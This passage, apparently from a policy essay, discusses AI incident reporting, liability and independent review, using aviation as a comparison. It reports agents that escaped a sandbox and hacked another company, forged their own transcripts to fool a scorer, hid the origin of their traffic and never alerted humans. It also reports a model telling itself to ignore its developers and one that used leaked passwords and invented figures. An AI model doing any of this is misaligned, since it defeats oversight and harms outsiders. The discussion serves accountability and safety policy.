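Reviewers and auditors cannot control who uses what they find. The invented company's review of the web-shop orders would record that two engineers had noticed the dangerous setting in the previous month, that the only person who checked launches had moved to other work, and that nobody had blocked real payment pages. Another AI company could use these findings to check its own tests. The retailer's lawyer could use them to argue that the company should have known of the danger and could easily have removed it, which is much of what the retailer would have to prove in a negligence claim.

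Hoefer describes the same conflict on a larger scale. A candid account of an AI incident may set out what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details are as useful to a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor as to another developer. For example, OpenAI's timeline of the Hugging Face incident includes the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. Anyone trying to prevent a repeat would study that decision, and so would anyone suing OpenAI.

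Some companies respond to this risk by writing less down. American courts usually let a company withhold a document that its lawyers commissioned in preparation for a lawsuit, so after a data breach companies often have outside lawyers hire the technical investigators. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty lawyers, insurers, investigators and others for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), and found that lawyers often told investigators not to put recommendations, or even a final report, in writing. The engineers who had to fix the weakness might then never read an explanation of it. Interviews can't show how common this is, but AI companies would have the same reason to avoid written findings.

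### Protecting employees and protecting companies

Just culture's reasons for protecting employees mostly don't apply to companies, which weakens the case for solving this problem by giving companies the same protection. Employees make honest slips that punishment can't prevent, and they rarely control the conditions behind those slips. The company does control those conditions, because its leaders decide the budget, staffing and deadlines.

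Companies also respond to costs in a way that a tired engineer can't. Suppose a monitor costs $1 million a year and would prevent incidents that cost outsiders $3 million a year. The monitor is worth having, but a company that never pays for harm to outsiders saves $1 million by doing without it. If it has to compensate them, it saves $2 million by buying the monitor. A promise to learn from each incident provides no such incentive. A company could publish a frank review of every incident and win praise for its openness, yet leave the damage to be paid for by the people it harmed, who never agreed to take the risk.

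In aviation, an FAA programme lets an airline avoid a fine by reporting its own violation, provided that the violation was inadvertent, the airline has stopped it and the FAA did not already know. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines reported that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. The FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure, although the airline went on flying the planes for days. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress, and the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, which Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009. The programme's conditions were sensible, but the supervisor who applied them had become too friendly with the airline.

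This is a good argument against a general amnesty for companies, but a much weaker one against blame-free reviews, since a company can compensate the retailer without disciplining the engineer. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by making companies pay for certain kinds of harm whether or not they were careless, as American courts already do for activities such as blasting. The retailer would then have to prove only that the agent caused the loss, and the company's candid review would matter much less in court. But careful companies would have to pay too, and anyone seeking punitive damages would still want to know what the leaders had known.

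### How the National Transportation Safety Board separates causes from fault

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States, and serious accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress created it in 1967 and made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974, so its investigators could criticise the department's agencies, including the FAA. The NTSB establishes the facts, determines the "probable cause" and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone, suspend a licence or order a repair. Under its rules, investigations have no opposing parties and do not determine anyone's liability or blame.

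After a serious crash, NTSB investigators go to the site, take control of the wreckage and collect records, which they can demand by subpoena. They usually invite the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union to contribute technical staff, because these people know the aircraft best. The NTSB does not accept lawyers or insurers in this role. The invited organisations help gather facts and can submit their own view of the cause, but NTSB staff write the analysis and the Board's members vote on it.

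Federal law bars the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. The NTSB applies this rule to its conclusions, including the probable cause, but not to its investigators' separate factual reports. Its staff may testify about what they observed but not about their opinions. A victim's family can sue the airline, obtain its maintenance records and hire experts to interpret them, but it can't show the jury what the NTSB concluded. In the web-shop case, under a similar rule, the retailer could obtain the launch log but couldn't use as evidence the reviewer's opinion that the open network contributed to the orders.

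The protection covers lawsuits for damages but not criminal trials, and the FBI takes over if a crash appears to be a deliberate crime. The NTSB's conclusions can also closely resemble blame. When a Colgan Air plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, killing 50 people, the Board gave the probable cause as the captain's wrong response to a stall warning. It listed the airline's procedures only among the contributing factors.

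Organisations invited to take part in an investigation have a conflict of interest, because they expect to be sued. A RAND study warned in 2000 that this could make the arrangement unreliable when a lot of money was at stake. In the Colgan case, the families' lawsuit brought out emails in 2011 in which managers had doubted whether the captain was ready to fly that type of plane. The NTSB had reportedly never received them. Lawsuits can therefore discourage candour, but they can also uncover facts that a cooperative investigation missed. This is a strong reason to protect an investigator's conclusions but leave the original records open to the courts.

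### The outside review of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI could choose whether to let outsiders examine the Hugging Face incident. It invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, to examine it. The security company CrowdStrike and other advisers separately checked OpenAI's key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain the terms of their review in unusual detail in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

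| | An NTSB investigation | The METR and Redwood review |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The NTSB, by law | OpenAI, by invitation |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed seven questions |
| Access | Wreckage, and records by subpoena | What OpenAI supplied, and talks with nine of its researchers |
| Time | Usually one to two years | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits |
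| Control over publication | The Board | OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public |
| Repairs | Recommendations, which the NTSB follows up | Outside the scope |
| Use in lawsuits | The Board's conclusions are barred | No special protection |

The full report gives the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, while Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published a day later under the same title, gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined. The shorter period covers the incident itself, and almost all the data came from it. The decision of 27 June fell within the longer period, but the reviewers had little material on it. The agreed scope also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation. The first sighting of the message board, in late May, was too early to be included.

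The data improved during the review. On their first two visits, the reviewers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that used the message board for something else. The reviewers pointed this out, and for their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the board. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their understanding had "shifted greatly". For example, they learned that "PHASEONE" in the messages was the name of an agent, not a stage of some group project as they had thought. The agent's successor had taken part of the name and was coordinating hundreds of others.

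The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and 1.2 million message-board entries. Three people working for six days would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day. The reviewers instead relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. Jackson and Ford report that Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation".

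Other limits could affect the conclusions. The reviewers could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, so they could not test what it would have done in a different situation. About 7% of the transcripts contained commands the agents had faked. The fakes the reviewers found were all small and obvious, but good ones would have been harder to spot. The reviewers were also not asked how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

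OpenAI allowed the reviewers to say whether it had removed anything important, and they said it had not, apart from cuts that they marked. It limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private version. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They stand by their conclusions, but admitted they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their wording. An NTSB investigator has much less reason to worry about this, because an airline can't decline the next investigation.

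Jackson and Ford rightly object that a company with strong incentives of its own chose the investigators and decided what they saw. The review still produced findings that a purely internal inquiry might have missed or kept private. For example, the reviewers found that none of the agents had tried to alert a human and that only a handful had considered it. The test itself also encouraged cheating, since its designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the way the instructions require.

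According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data. Companies will probably resist the training data analysis most, because training data and methods are among their most valuable secrets. NTSB investigators also handle commercial secrets, so confidentiality alone is a poor reason to refuse.

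### What companies have to report

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an authority within 24 hours. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage
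- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

California's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A paper by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes an intrusion that lasted several days and reached accounts at other online services. But nobody was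 hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion.

Deception is the hardest question to decide. The agents faked parts of their own records, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and seldom thought about hiding anything from people. A strict official could argue that the faked records subverted OpenAI's monitoring, but would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer could readily dispute.

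The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Code of Practice adds deadlines, counted from when the company becomes aware of the incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry. The Next Web points out that the reports go to officials, not the public.

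New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred. Its framework otherwise resembles California's, so it would probably not have required a report of the Hugging Face hack either.

The broadest American definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a non-binding federal document. Three agencies published it in October 2026: NIST, which sets technical standards; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which works on cybersecurity. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the government's most detailed guidance on securing the closed environments in which companies test models. The document's ten practices run from preparation to reporting, and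 the last three cover telling affected parties, the government and the public.

The agencies define a control incident as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that breaks its operator's stated or implied limits. It can happen during development, testing or use, and it counts even if nobody outside the company notices. Actions that an attacker tricked the agent into taking do not count. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

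| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | The Hugging Face hack | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Death, injury, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Below the threshold, according to the state | Mostly excluded |
| EU AI Act and Code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code | OpenAI notified the authorities | Excluded |
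| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours | Not yet in force | Mostly excluded |
| Federal practices | Control incidents | Voluntary | Fits the definition | Included |

Anthropic's visa applications also fit the federal definition, because the agent left the practice form for the real one. The thirty-one web-shop orders are harder to classify. The engineer told the agent to shop, and a wrong setting sent it to a real store, so it mostly followed its instructions. A strict reader might call this human error and exclude it, along with the two earlier slips. A company that copied the federal definition into its own rules would then learn nothing from any of these incidents, so companies should use a broader definition internally.

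The federal practices could gain some force through California. SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, lets the state accept federal rules, or even guidance, in place of its own if they are at least as strict about reporting critical safety incidents. Hoefer reports that the White House's AI task force has also said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. It is unclear what would happen to a company that did not comply.

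### What companies choose to disclose

*Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, by Fried and Sabin (16 September 2026), sets a timetable for OpenAI's disclosures. When an employee flags a case that is ready to disclose, OpenAI will publish it within six business days. A case that needs a minor investigation will take up to 12 business days, and more complex cases, generally those involving other organisations, will take longer. Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can appeal to senior leaders.

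This is an improvement, because OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how much an incident matters. None of the six cases it published that day would have triggered any of the legal duties. In one, an unreleased model wrote 27 summaries for itself that included instructions to ignore its developers' messages. In another, a model searched the internet for other people's leaked passwords and made up figures it couldn't find.

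The timetable is weakest for the cases that matter most to outsiders. An incident that harmed another company, like the Hugging Face hack, would go on the slow track, which has no published limit. Lawyers and security staff can also delay publication. The deadlines don't help until someone notices a problem. One of the six cases dated from October of the previous year, and most of the delay over Anthropic's false police tip came before the company noticed it.

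Companies can also warn each other privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have an information-sharing agreement. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement lets them exchange information about flaws that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to frontier models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Institute found that the details of how companies use the agreement are unclear.

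In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum calls for warnings to reach the right people in time. A private channel lets a company describe an unrepaired weakness without alerting attackers. If OpenAI had warned other developers in June that agents were leaving messages in a shared software store, they could have checked their own systems. But the Forum's agreement mostly concerns dangerous abilities and attacks on models, so it may not clearly cover a model that crosses a boundary by itself. Outsiders also can't tell whether anyone sent a warning, and non-member businesses may not receive one.

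Anyone can read public databases, but they contain much less detail. Most entries in the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor come from news stories, so they overrepresent incidents that journalists hear about. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Such a list can show that a behaviour recurs at different companies, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many cases remain private or how many tasks the agents performed. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) suggest combining compulsory reports with voluntary ones and reports from the public, which would help because each source misses different cases.

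### GovAI's proposals and the experience of other industries

GovAI makes seven recommendations. Governments should require reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. They should require independent investigations of the most serious cases, make it easier to tell whose AI agent took an action, and specify which records developers must keep. They should try out safe harbours, which are rules that protect a company from certain penalties if it meets set conditions. Developers should have to plan repairs, and somebody should check the repairs and share the lessons.

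The best available comparison is with nine reporting systems from several hazardous industries, which Wei and Heim (2025) study in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. They compare features including the systems' goals, who sends and receives reports, whether reporting is compulsory and what happens afterwards. They count near misses as incidents. Nine cases can show which designs are workable, but not which prevents the most harm.

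Events in 2026 strongly support several of GovAI's proposals. The worst known incidents happened during testing, so a law that covered only released products would miss them. Better records would also have helped Wijk and colleagues, who had to reconstruct the times of individual actions because the transcripts didn't include them. Most of the transcripts also had small gaps. Aviation regulators solved a similar problem by requiring airliners to carry flight recorders. For repairs, the NTSB's experience suggests a modest version of GovAI's last proposal. The Department of Transportation may reject the Board's recommendations, but it must respond to them within 90 days.

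Tracing agents to their developers would be harder. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion four days before it and OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible, so a reliable label on each agent's traffic would have saved time. But some of these agents were looking for ways to disguise where their traffic came from, and such an agent would probably remove its label. Developers would need to attach the label at a gateway the agent can't alter, and keep logs they can search when another company reports an attack.

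### Compulsory reports of near misses

Near misses are attractive to study because they are so common. Paper Notes' *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a summary of Wei and Heim's study, gives an estimate that they are 300 times as common as harmful events, and hospital figures in which 82% of safety events caused no injury and under 1% caused a serious one. These ratios depend heavily on what people count, and frequent small events may have different causes from rare disasters, as the BP refinery case illustrates. AI near misses are probably most informative when they involve the barriers that would also have to stop a disaster, such as the isolation of a test machine.

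The main difficulty is deciding what to report. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 ends in something that might count as a near miss. It would have to file 3,650 reports a year. NASA handles far more than that, but its staff have long experience, and a small state office could easily be overwhelmed. Under a vague standard such as "reasonably foreseeable risk", one company could also report 2,000 events while another with the same record reported 20, which would make the honest company look worse.

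Aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must immediately tell the NTSB about certain listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, even if there was no accident. Pilots can voluntarily report most other slips to NASA. An AI regulator could similarly list a few events that companies must report, such as an agent reaching the internet from a closed test, using somebody else's password or altering its own logs. Other events could be reported voluntarily.

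With such a list, OpenAI would have had to report the forbidden internet access that its staff saw in late May. A report might have prevented the incident, but only if the staff recognised that the rule applied and someone at the regulator understood the report. The rule would at least have required OpenAI to tell someone outside the team that saw the problem.

### A safe harbour for early candour

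According to the same summary, reporting systems can pursue both safety learning and accountability, but few do. American aviation mostly assigns these goals to different bodies. The FAA punishes, NASA collects confidential reports and the NTSB investigates. GovAI wants governments to encourage candour and make companies fix their failures, which suggests that the office receiving candid reports should not also impose fines.

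How much a safe harbour encourages candour depends on what it covers. Suppose an incident has cost outsiders $4 million and carries a fine of $1 million. A company that reports it expects to pay $5 million. A company that stays silent has a 10% chance of being found out and paying the $5 million plus an extra penalty for concealment. Silence is cheaper on average unless that extra penalty exceeds $45 million (0.10 × 50 = 5). A safe harbour that waives the fine for companies that report lowers this threshold only to $35 million (0.10 × 40 = 4), because most of the cost of reporting is compensation. By comparison, California's maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation.

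| Arrangement | Extra penalty needed to make reporting the cheaper choice |
|---|---|
| No safe harbour, 10% chance of discovery | $45 million |
| Fine waived, 10% chance of discovery | $35 million |
| Fine waived, 50% chance of discovery | $3 million |

Raising the chance of discovery, through outside auditors, protected whistleblowers and agents that others can trace, makes far more difference here than waiving the fine. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the AI policy institute IAPS, offers another option, in which developers would pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they took part in the reporting scheme in good faith. Losing a large deposit would work like a penalty for concealment, and a regulator would already hold the money. The proposal also includes a safe harbour, but only from liability that arises from taking part in the scheme.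 That limit seems right, because a company would still be liable for the incident itself.

Companies have much less to lose by reporting near misses. There is no victim to compensate, so waiving the fine removes almost all of the immediate legal cost. A company might still worry that a future plaintiff could use an old report to prove that it knew about a danger. Congress addressed a similar worry in a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Under the law, courts may not admit the report that a company sends to the government, or documents written only to prepare it, but the company's ordinary logs and emails remain available as evidence. This rule resembles the NTSB's and would be a good model for AI.

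The Southwest case suggests further conditions. The company should have to report the problem before anyone else exposes it, stop the dangerous activity at once and complete a repair by an agreed date. Someone other than its usual inspector should confirm that the activity has stopped and the repair is complete. The protection should also not renew indefinitely. If the invented company had reported its first wrong launch in good faith, it should have paid no fine. By the third wrong launch, with the default still unchanged, it would struggle to justify the same treatment. The retailer should then be free to use the launch logs to show how long the problem had gone on.
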